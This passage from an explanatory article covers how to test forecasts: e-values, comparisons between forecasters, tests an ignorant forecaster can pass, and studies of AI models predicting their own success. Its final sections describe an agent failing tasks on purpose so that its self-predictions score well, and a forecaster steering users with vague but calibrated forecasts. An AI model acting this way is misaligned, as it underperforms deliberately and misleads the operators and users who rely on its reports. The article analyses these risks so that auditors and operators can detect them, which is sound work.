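The dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common trends, shows how a single test can miss calibration errors. In the United States, its forecast ranges were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, so the model looked well calibrated when the two periods were combined. In the euro area, the model was well calibrated until inflation surged after the pandemic, when its ranges became too narrow. The e-value stayed near 1 for years and then rose sharply, while the ordinary test pooled the failure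 with the long well-calibrated period before it.

Bayesian vector autoregressions, which model many economic series together, were overconfident in both regions. In the United States, their e-values rose sharply during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, reaching between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶ depending on the version and how far ahead it forecast. The ordinary test detected no problem with their one-month forecasts. In the euro area, one version's three-month forecasts had crossed the alarm threshold by mid-2021.

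Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models often gave more trustworthy ranges than the other models did. But in the 1990s, notable evidence built up against even the "no change" model's one-month forecasts for the United States.

The e-values were less useful for longer forecasts. A twelve-month forecast needs twelve streams, and there were only 175 monthly forecasts for the euro area, or about 15 per stream. For the US "no change" model, the ordinary test gave p-values from 0.001 to 0.005 at the longer horizons, while the e-values showed little evidence of a problem. The e-values may have missed real faults, but the ordinary test may also have exaggerated them, because it assumes independent values and twelve-month forecasts made in neighbouring months have eleven months in common.

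### Comparing two forecasters

The same kind of bet can test whether one forecaster is better than another. Suppose forecaster A gives an event 80% and forecaster B gives it 60%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster closer to the true probability has the better expected score, so A does better than B if that probability is above 70%. To test the claim that A is at least as good as B, the evaluator bets that the probability is below 70%. In their case study, Henzi and Ziegel assume a probability three-quarters of the way from A's forecast to B's, which here is 65%. The stake is then multiplied by 0.65/0.70 = 0.93 if the event happens and by 0.35/0.30 = 1.17 if it doesn't.

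If B had said 60% throughout the last batch of the invented log, this bet would have grown only to 1.4. The 66% hit rate is strong evidence against forecasts of 80%, but it is too close to 70% to show that forecasts of 60% are better.

Henzi and Ziegel used such bets to compare methods of forecasting rain at four European airports, with data from 2007 to 2017. In one comparison of next-day forecasts, the bet's value passed 10 after 9% of the test data at one airport, 27% at another and 85% at Zurich. An evaluator who accepted 10 as enough evidence could have stopped at those points.

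The test has a weakness when neither forecaster is always better. It tests the claim that A is at least as good as B on every occasion, given the information available. If A is much better from Monday to Saturday and B is slightly better on Sundays, the claim is false and a powerful enough test will reject it, even though A is the better forecaster overall. At Brussels, the e-value for one pair of methods was about 130, although their average Brier scores differed by only 0.001 and an ordinary test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.07.

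Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead test whether one forecaster has been better on average. For each question, they define the expected difference in scores given everything that could have influenced the outcome. Nobody can observe this expected difference, but the observed difference deviates from it by errors that average zero, so betting on these errors is a fair game even if both forecasters' skill keeps changing. From this they derive an e-value and a range for the average expected difference so far. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average at every moment, not just at one planned time.

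An ordinary range doesn't have this property. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* compares its new ranges with those from the fixed-time method in *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012), using a simulation of 10,000 forecasts with abrupt changes in skill. The chance that the fixed-time range had missed the true average at least once rose far above 5% and kept rising. The new ranges never missed it, though they were wider.

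Choe and Ramdas also compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had the better average Brier score by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and the e-value of 2,979 is strong evidence of this tiny difference. Their method gave a different answer from Henzi and Ziegel's on the airport data for one pair of forecasting methods at Frankfurt. There was strong evidence that the first of the pair had been better at some point, but not that it had been better on average.

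When skill changes over time, the forecaster with the better average so far may now be the worse one. Suppose A's expected Brier score is 0.02 better than B's on the first 300 questions and 0.04 worse on the next 100. A is still ahead by 0.005 on average after 400 questions, and with enough questions in the same proportions a valid test would confirm it. But B is probably the better choice for question 401. Choe and Ramdas stress that their results describe which forecaster has done better, and that predicting which will do better requires assuming that the future resembles the past. Restarting the comparison at planned points, as with the bets on a single forecaster, makes a recent reversal easier to detect, but the evaluator still has to assume that the reversal will last.

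## Checking whether a good record could be earned without knowledge

A forecaster that knows nothing about the questions can pass some tests of its record by tracking its past errors and correcting for them. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a simple example. The forecaster says 0% on the first question. After that, it says 100% if the previous event happened and 0% if it didn't.

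Let *y*ₜ be 1 if event *t* happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over *T* questions, the forecasts are 0, *y*₁, *y*₂, and so on up to *y*ₜ for the second-last question, so their sum leaves out only the last outcome. Therefore

average outcome − average forecast = (last outcome)/*T*

The difference between the two averages is either 0 or 1/*T*, so after 400 questions it is at most a quarter of a percentage point, whatever the outcomes were.

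If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, this forecaster is wrong on every question after the first. Over 400 such questions, its average forecast is 49.75% and 50% of the events happen, but its Brier score is 0.9975, where the worst possible is 1. A close match between the average forecast and the share of events that happen is therefore no evidence of skill.

### Why a predictable forecaster can always fail

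This forecaster clearly fails a calibration check, because in the alternating sequence the events it gives 100% never happen. A forecaster passes only if, for every probability it uses, the events given that probability happen that often.

In 1982 Dawid proved that people who forecast by consistently updating one set of probabilities must be certain they will be calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. He imagined weather that depends on the forecast, so that, for example, the chance of rain is 80% whenever the forecast is 30%. If the chance of rain always differs from the forecast in this way, the frequency of rain never matches the forecast.

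Dawid gave an even simpler construction, in which an opponent knows the forecaster's rule and can calculate its next forecast. If the forecast is below 50%, the opponent makes the event happen, and otherwise prevents it. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. This works against any rule that doesn't involve chance.

### How random forecasts escape

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's rule and all its past forecasts picks the outcomes, as long as the opponent picks each outcome before seeing the forecaster's random choice.

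Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) gives a later method that makes it easier to see why this works. Suppose the forecaster uses only whole percentages. For each percentage, it keeps a surplus, which is how many events with that forecast happened, minus how many should have happened if the forecast were right. The surplus at 0% can't be negative, and the surplus at 100% can't be positive. So there must be either a percentage with a surplus of zero, which the forecaster can safely use, or two neighbouring percentages where the surplus changes from positive to negative, in which case it picks one of the two at random.

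Suppose the surplus is +3 at 49% and −1 at 50%. The forecaster says 49% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so that the two surpluses, weighted by these probabilities, cancel. The sum of the squared surpluses is now 3² + 1² = 10. The table shows what it becomes:

| | If the forecast is 49% | If the forecast is 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 13.3 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Event does not happen | 7.3 | 11.3 | 10.3 |

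The opponent can't do better with one outcome than with the other. The sum of squares grows slowly, so the surpluses become small compared with the number of forecasts, and the remaining error is at most about the gap between neighbouring values.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that, against such an opponent, the calibration error of randomised forecasts can't in general shrink faster than 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes about four times as many forecasts. They also study forecasters that avoid randomness by giving a short interval instead of one number.

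### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first presented in 2005) describes a general way to choose each forecast so that it cancels past errors. An imaginary sceptic bets against the forecasts, much like an evaluator building up an e-value. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a stake *S*(*p*) for every probability *p* that the forecaster might give. A positive stake is a bet that the event will happen, and a negative stake that it won't. The sceptic's gain is *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

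The forecaster looks for a probability at which the stake is zero. If the sceptic would bet on the event at every probability, the forecaster says 100%, and if the sceptic would always bet against it, the forecaster says 0%. In all three cases, the sceptic can't gain. One of these options is always available as long as the stakes change smoothly with *p*. For example, a sceptic who would bet on the event at 60% and against it at 80% must stake zero at some probability in between. A system that knew an evaluator's bets in advance could therefore keep the e-value from ever rising above 1.

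To get calibrated forecasts, the forecaster invents a sceptic who looks for calibration errors. The stake is

*S*(*p*) = Σ*K*(*p*, *p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

where the sum covers all past forecasts *p*ᵢ, and *K* is large for forecasts close to *p* and almost zero for distant ones. The stake at 80% is negative if events given about 80% have happened too rarely. The forecaster chooses a probability where nearby past errors cancel, without even reading the next question.

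This method doesn't involve chance, so Dawid's opponent can still make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecasts then get closer to 50%, some just below and some just above. Someone who can't distinguish 49.999% from 50.001% will see forecasts of 50% for events that happen about half the time. Vovk and colleagues point out that no observer with limited precision could detect the fault.

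### Intervals with the right coverage

A forecaster can also manipulate the record of its prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. Suppose a system gives 90% intervals for monthly inflation. After each miss, it widens the next interval by 0.9 percentage points, and after each hit, it narrows it by 0.1. If *M* of *T* intervals miss, the width changes by

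0.9*M* − 0.1(*T* − *M*) = *M* − 0.1*T*

Suppose the width always stays within 10 points of its starting value. After 400 forecasts, the number of misses, *M*, must then be between 30 and 50, so the intervals contain the true value between 87.5% and 92.5% of the time. The only information the system needs is whether the last interval missed.

Perdomo and Recht describe a version that doesn't look at the outcomes. The forecaster gives an upper limit that should hold 90% of the time. Whenever the success rate so far is 90% or less, the forecaster gives the highest possible value, which is sure to succeed. Otherwise the forecaster gives the lowest possible value, which is sure to fail. After 400 forecasts, the success rate is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 90%, although every limit was useless. An auditor should therefore check the width of the intervals as well as their coverage.

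### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, examine how far this problem extends beyond calibration. In their model, before any outcome is known, an expert gives the tester a theory that states the probability of the next event after every possible history. A test is manipulable if an ignorant person can choose a theory at random in a way that will probably pass, whatever the outcomes.

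They report that an expert without knowledge can pass any test that meets two conditions. The test must almost never reject a theory that gives the true probabilities, and it must depend only on the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, not on what the expert would have forecast if events had gone differently. Calibration tests, including those that check many subsequences, meet both conditions. An expert without knowledge can also pass some tests that use the whole theory, such as those that can accept a theory after a finite number of outcomes.

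The reason is that the true theory will probably pass, whatever the world is like. A standard theorem about two-player games then implies that there is a single random way of choosing theories that does almost as well in every possible world.

Keeping the choice of test secret doesn't fully solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if the tester draws a test of this kind at random, an ignorant expert who knows the odds of each test can still pass with high probability. But the expert may need a lot of computing power. They cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a lot of computation to manipulate, and note that nobody can manipulate every such test at once.

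### A test that resists manipulation

Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that no method of choosing theories at random can be sure to pass. The tester starts with a list of outcome sequences that includes at least one continuation of every possible beginning. She gives each sequence a limit, which is the number of real outcomes that must match it from the start. She sets the limits so that, according to the theory, the outcomes have only a tiny chance of reaching any of them without matching a listed sequence forever. The test repeats this with ever smaller chances and rejects the theory if the outcomes reach at least one limit every time.

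A true theory passes the test with probability one. But if someone picks a theory at random, some sequences of outcomes will always lead almost certainly to rejection, because following a listed sequence for long enough exceeds the limits of nearly every theory they might have picked. A modified version of the test can reject a theory after a finite number of outcomes, but it has a small chance of rejecting a true one.

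The drawback is that the expert must reveal the whole theory in advance. For 400 yes-or-no events, this would mean stating a probability for the next event after every possible history, or about 10¹²⁰ probabilities. A frozen copy of an AI model could in principle answer questions about any particular history, but a system that searches the live web could not, because nobody can supply the news that would have followed events that never happened.

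The guarantee is also weak. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that an ignorant expert could fail, not that failure is likely. For any finite list of ways the world might be, the expert can still choose a theory that will very probably pass in all of them.

### Comparing two forecasters

It is easier to find out which of two forecasters is better than whether one of them is right. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, multiply the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the products are *F* and *G*, they give the first forecaster a rank of *F*/(*F* + *G*). They imagine one forecaster who always gives rain 60% and another who always gives it 10%, when rain really depends on a fair coin. If it rains on five days out of ten, the ratio of the products is

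(0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵) / (0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵) = 135

The first forecaster's rank is 135/136, or more than 99%, although both forecasters are wrong.

Randomizing forecasts doesn't help an ignorant forecaster beat an informed rival. Suppose the rival gives the true probabilities, and we multiply together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened. The ratio of the ignorant forecaster's product to the rival's behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the two keep giving clearly different forecasts, the test can reliably identify the informed one within a fixed number of those forecasts, but it may remain inconclusive if their forecasts are nearly the same. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that any test that never ranks an informed expert below a rival must sometimes be inconclusive.

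Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test checks the frequency of events for every combination of the forecasters' probabilities. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an informed forecaster correctly gives half of the days an 80% chance and the other half 20%. An ignorant forecaster says 50% every day:

| Informed forecast | Ignorant forecast | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% |
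| 20% | 50% | 20% |

Both forecasters are calibrated when tested alone, but in the joint test the ignorant one is off by 30 points in each row. An informed expert always passes the joint test in the long run, whatever the others do. But if no forecaster is informed, neither kind of comparison can reveal what none of them knows.

### Contracts that only the informed accept

An evaluator could also use a contract that penalizes failure to screen out charlatans, but this works only if the test can't be manipulated. Suppose a forecaster receives $1 for its forecasts and pays $10 if they fail a test that has a 5% chance of rejecting the true probabilities. An expert who knows those probabilities expects to gain 50 cents and will accept. If the test is manipulable, a charlatan can keep the chance of failure low and will accept too.

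*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) proves that, for events with a finite number of possible outcomes, no contract can separate experts from charlatans if the experts can't learn anything more after accepting it. An expert might hold any of the beliefs that a charlatan might hold, so a contract that attracts every expert also attracts every charlatan.

They then define an expert as someone who can find things out. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome happens. In their example, one of two possible outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. An expert can run a pilot study that correctly identifies the more likely one 75% of the time. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty without the study, but only a 37.5% chance with it.

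Suppose the payment is $37, the penalty is $80 and the study costs $4. If the expert's expected penalty is $30, the expert expects to gain 37 − 30 − 4 = $3, while a charlatan with the same initial belief expects to lose $3 and should refuse. An expert who begins with a strong opinion can accept without running the study, but so can a charlatan who is confident without good reason. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can keep out charlatans of every possible belief.

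The method assumes that the forecaster cares about average profit and that the evaluator knows roughly how much the study costs and how much it helps. An AI system has no money to lose, so in practice a contract like this would test its developer.

### Steering users with calibrated forecasts

A forecaster can pass a calibration test while withholding some of what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives rain an 80% chance after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one. The forecaster could instead say 60% on two-thirds of the days after rain and one-third of the days after dry weather, and 40% on the rest. These vaguer forecasts are also perfectly calibrated.

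Suppose the forecaster also sells 60-cent tickets that pay $1 if it rains, and a customer buys one whenever the forecast is at least 60%. With honest forecasts, the customer buys on 50 days out of 100 and makes an average profit of 20 cents per ticket. To sell more, the forecaster can say 60% on all 50 days with an 80% chance of rain and on 25 of the days with a 20% chance. It rains on about 40 + 5 = 45 of these 75 days, or 60%, as forecast. The forecaster sells 75 tickets instead of 50, and the customer's average profit falls to zero.

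Calibration still gives the customer some protection. The forecaster can mix 80% and 20% days to produce any forecast in between, but it can't regularly forecast 90% without failing the test. Jain and Perchet also prove that someone who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as they would by always taking the same action. Here the customer breaks even, as they would by never buying, while buying every day would lose 10 cents a day.

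Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that benefits when users spend more time on it. Vague forecasts lead users to stay and look for more information, but precise ones improve the platform's reputation. In one case, the platform does best by saying 15% and 85% when it knows the chances are 5% and 95%. Their result assumes that failing the test carries a heavy penalty and that the world follows a stable pattern. An ignorant forecaster can also pass the test, but it generally has less power to steer users because it can't tell which days to mix.

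### What an auditor can do

Scoring discrimination as well as calibration is the most useful protection. *Calibeating* recommends identifying expertise by the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error small. In the ticket example, the vague forecasts reduce discrimination from 0.09 to 0.03, while the calibration error stays at zero. The results about manipulable tests don't apply to this check because it can fail a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. For example, someone who correctly gives every coin toss a 50% chance has no discrimination. The auditor therefore needs another forecaster's results on the same questions to judge how much discrimination was possible.

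Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every other bounded proper score (the log score is unbounded). But the choice of score can still change how forecasters compare on discrimination. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which matches or beats the other under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. An auditor should use a score that reflects the decisions people will make with the forecasts.

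As a further protection, the auditor can test subgroups that the forecaster couldn't plan for. Suppose a system says 50% on 100 political questions, of which 80 come true, and on 100 sports questions, of which 20 come true. It is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 30 points in each group, which is six standard errors if the outcomes are independent. A system that expected a test by topic could correct its errors separately for each topic. The auditor should therefore choose the groups after the forecasts are fixed but, as with any split of the record, before seeing the outcomes.

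The auditor should also run a simple error-correcting forecaster on the same questions, with access to the same past outcomes. In the invented log, where the hit rate fell with each batch, a simple forecaster could give every event the hit rate from the previous batch, provided those outcomes were already known. These are the Brier scores for the last 300 questions:

| Batch | System's forecast | Simple forecast | System's score | Simple forecaster's score |
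|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 86% | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 80% | 82% | 0.196 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 80% | 74% | 0.244 | 0.231 |
| Average | | | 0.196 | 0.193 |

The difference of 0.003 could easily be luck, but forecasting the recent base rate without reading any of the questions did at least as well as the system. The log therefore contains no evidence that the system's forecasts used any information beyond that base rate. This comparison assumes that someone other than the system worded the questions. If the system chose whether to predict that each event would happen or wouldn't, the base rate reflects those choices, which may have required knowledge. The auditor should then calculate the base rate from the original wording of the questions.

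An AI developer could produce such a record without meaning to deceive anyone. It is sensible to adjust a model's probabilities to match its recent hit rates, but any calibration this adds comes from past outcomes, not from the model's understanding of the next question.

### When an error-correcting forecaster is still useful

A forecaster that only corrects its errors can still be useful for decisions. Foster and Hart show that calibration error, measured by the gains and losses from a particular decision, equals the user's regret. Regret is how much more the user could have gained by replacing the action taken at each forecast with the best one in hindsight. If the calibration error disappears under every bounded proper score, so does the average regret, whatever the user's goals.

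Perdomo and Recht give a bound for a simpler kind of regret, which compares the user's choices with the best single action. If the outcome can change the cost of any action by at most $1, their method limits total regret over *T* decisions to 2√(2*T*) dollars. This is up to 14 cents per decision after 400 decisions and 1.4 cents after 40,000, so the guarantee is useful only for long series of routine decisions.

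The method can also use other people's knowledge. If the forecaster sees the forecasts of ten experts before making its own, a version of the method keeps its average Brier score over T questions within ln(10)/(2T) of the best expert's. For 400 questions, that is less than 0.003. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which expert is best, but if all ten are poor, its forecasts may be poor too. Perdomo and Recht stress that forecasts with this kind of guarantee are only as good as the baseline.

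Error correction can also respond to changes in the world. Vovk and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 random zeros and ones, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. During the random part, its forecasts almost matched the running frequency of ones. They fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose again but lingered around 50%.

All these guarantees require each outcome to be known before the next forecast, so they fail when many forecasts depend on one unknown outcome, as in the clusters example. Error correction is therefore better suited to forecasting daily electricity demand than to answering a series of questions about next year's election. Where it works well, the user can run a simple version without paying for an expert.

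## Scoring an AI system's predictions about itself

In tests so far, AI systems have mostly been too confident about their own work, even though they seem better placed to forecast it than next year's election. They have also shown little sign of knowing more about themselves than an outsider does. Better self-predictions would be useful because if a coding agent could tell beforehand which bugs it would fail to fix, its operator could give those bugs to a person.

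### Three kinds of self-prediction

An AI system can predict whether it will succeed at a task before trying it, judge afterward whether it succeeded, or predict how it will behave in a certain kind of situation.

| Target | Example | What to log | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before trying | A 70% chance of fixing a bug | The forecast, made before any work, and the limits on time and tools | Brier score and AUC |
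| Success after trying | A 90% chance that the finished fix works | The forecast, the finished work and the result of hidden tests | Brier score and AUC |
| Future behaviour | Giving up a correct answer in 10% of cases when a user objects | The predicted rate for each situation, and the measured rate over many runs | Correlation and average error |

The system should try every task it forecasts. If it skips the tasks it expects to fail, those forecasts can't be checked. The timing of the forecast also matters, because a model that reasons before answering might solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and then report that success as a forecast.

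When a model predicts its own behaviour, correlation shows whether the situations with higher predicted rates also had higher measured rates. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. It is unaffected by the overall level of the predictions, so the evaluator also needs the average error. For example, a model that predicts rates of 5%, 10% and 15% when the true rates are 45%, 50% and 55% has a correlation of 1, although it understates every rate by 40 points.

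### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning and had them try the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they could solve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

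In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine paid tasks in a row. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and the model could decline. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the tasks and making a profit. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed after seeing its own failures. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, so their poor results came mainly from overestimating those chances.

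*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. The models forecast their success from the task description alone. The last column of the table shows the largest possible overestimate, since a forecast can't exceed 100%.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Overestimate (points) | Largest possible |
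|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite (100 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 27.2 |
| | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 44.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 58.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | 15 | 37.7 |
| | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 24 | 68.5 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 41 | 78.4 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, but it also had the least room for overconfidence. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B each overestimated their success rate by about half the maximum possible amount. As models get better at a benchmark, their overconfidence in percentage points must eventually shrink, even if they get no better at predicting their failures.

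GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. If each model had forecast its own average success rate for every task, GLM-5.2 would have scored about 0.20 and the small models about 0.25 or slightly less. An operator with a record of similar tasks could therefore have done better by using each model's average success rate instead of its self-predictions. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

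### Judgements after the work is done

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks that required changes to several files of real software. One copy of a model wrote each fix, and another copy estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished fix.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUC before the work | AUC after the work |
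|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts Gemini 3 Pro made after doing the work were 55 percentage points too high on average. Since the average squared error can't be smaller than the square of the average error, its Brier score must have been at least 0.55², or 0.30. Forecasting 22% every time would have scored better, at 0.17.

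Seeing the finished fix did not seem to improve the forecasts. All three models had a slightly higher AUC when forecasting before the work than after it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the forecast rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewing copy saw a plausible-looking fix, which then failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the forecasts for good and bad fixes by almost the same amount, so a simple statistical correction of the ordinary forecasts worked better. For the other two models, the forecasts fell further for bad fixes than for good ones. This may be a real improvement in telling good fixes from bad ones, but the sample is too small to be sure.

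Forecasts made partway through the work changed differently in the two studies. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on 500 other bug-fixing tasks. The difference may be partly because Barkan and colleagues had the agent doing the work make the forecasts, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate copy.

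None of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models probably succeed more often on the same tasks, so the studies' figures are a poor guide to how overconfident the newer models are.

### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

Privileged self-knowledge is information a model has about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) looked for it in *Strangers to Themselves* by giving different predictors the same information about a model and comparing their predictions of its behaviour. Their nine tests covered behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The nine models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they tested with and without reasoning.

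In the test with an objecting user, for example, they measured how often each model gave way in each exam subject, then checked whether its predictions were higher for the subjects where it gave way more often. These are the average correlations across models and tests:

| Predictor | Information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself | Its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
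| An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4 | The same measured behaviour | 0.28 |
| The model itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | No questions to any model | 0.53 |

The models' predictions about themselves were no better than the alternatives and sometimes worse, which suggests that they lack useful privileged self-knowledge. Given the same measured history, the outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a statistically significant advantage of 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). This comparison isn't conclusive, because Claude Sonnet 4 may be a better analyst than some of the small models. But the models predicted no better from their own history than from another model's. When they saw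 the exact questions, their answers matched their own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.25).

Another possible explanation is that the models all behaved alike, so there were no individual differences to predict. This was nearly true in the ability test, where models mostly found the same subjects hard. But in other tests, such as following company policy over a long task, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model.

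One result hints at self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' measured behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour. This remaining correlation could reflect self-knowledge, or the model could have noticed something in the questions that would have helped predict any model's behaviour.

Asking a model about itself also introduces a bias. When given only a description of the situation, the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. In the four tests where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the larger models' correlation was 0.36 when they were given the exact questions, compared with 0.32 for the smaller ones.

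*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in older models. The researchers asked four models to rate how well they could predict facts about people or things from data, such as a person's income from survey answers. These ratings were a less reliable guide to the models' success than measures based on their actual predictions, such as how widely the predictions varied.

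### Training better self-predictions

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to forecast its success at household tasks in a text-based game. At every step, the agent chose an action and gave the probability that it would complete the task. The training rewarded the agent for completing the task and for making forecasts with good Brier scores.

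With four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so forecasting 5.7% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.054. The 5.7% is lower than the agent's 20% success rate because failed attempts took more steps.

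AUC is better evidence that the agent learned something more. Over the first three steps, it rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained without a reward for accurate forecasts. Most of the gain came from the agent recognising which tasks it would fail. The agent did not get clearly better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, although it showed some early improvement at this in a second game.

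The step number can make an agent's forecasts look better than they are. In recordings from two of three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained agent's forecasts did. Evaluators should therefore compare forecasts made at the same step.

Blandfort and Pawar tried a different kind of training, in which four models learned from records of how readily they agreed with statements. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the evaluator must measure it again afterwards. Otherwise, they may score the new predictions against the model's old behaviour.

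Learning to predict single answers did not help models predict their general behaviour. After training on features of its next answer, such as the second word, Llama-3.3-70B got 74% of these right, up from 46%, but its correlation on the behaviour tests only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model has information about its next answer while producing it, but that no single computation contains its average behaviour across many situations.

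### When the forecaster can bring about the outcome

An agent can also improve the score of its self-predictions by changing what it does. Suppose it has a 70% chance of completing a task. If it tries and honestly forecasts 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it forecasts 0% and fails on purpose, it gets a perfect score of 0. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't change the probability of the event, so it doesn't apply here.

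Calibration is just as easy to manipulate. Suppose the 400 forecasts in the invented log were about the system's own tasks, and it could complete 380 of them. If it deliberately failed 60 of those, it would complete 320, and its 80% forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

One protection is to reward success as well as accurate forecasts. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for success and loses *w* times its Brier score. With a chance *p* of success, trying and forecasting honestly earns an average of

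*p* − *wp*(1 − *p*)

while deliberate failure with a forecast of 0% earns nothing. Trying is therefore better only if *w*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. If *w* is 1, this is true for every task that the agent has any chance of completing. If *w* is 5, an agent with a 70% chance does better by failing on purpose.

Hathidara's basic reward gave success and the Brier score equal weight, apart from a small extra term, so it did not favour deliberate failure. The success rate in the household game stayed at about 19–20%. The studies by Barkan, Suvarna, Kaddour and their colleagues did not train agents to score well on self-predictions, so they do not show whether an agent would learn to fail on purpose.

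Operators can also have a separate copy of the system make the forecast and not show that forecast to the agent that does the work. To check whether the agent fails deliberately, they can compare its success rates on similar tasks with and without a reward for accurate forecasts.

### Scoring forecasts that change their outcomes

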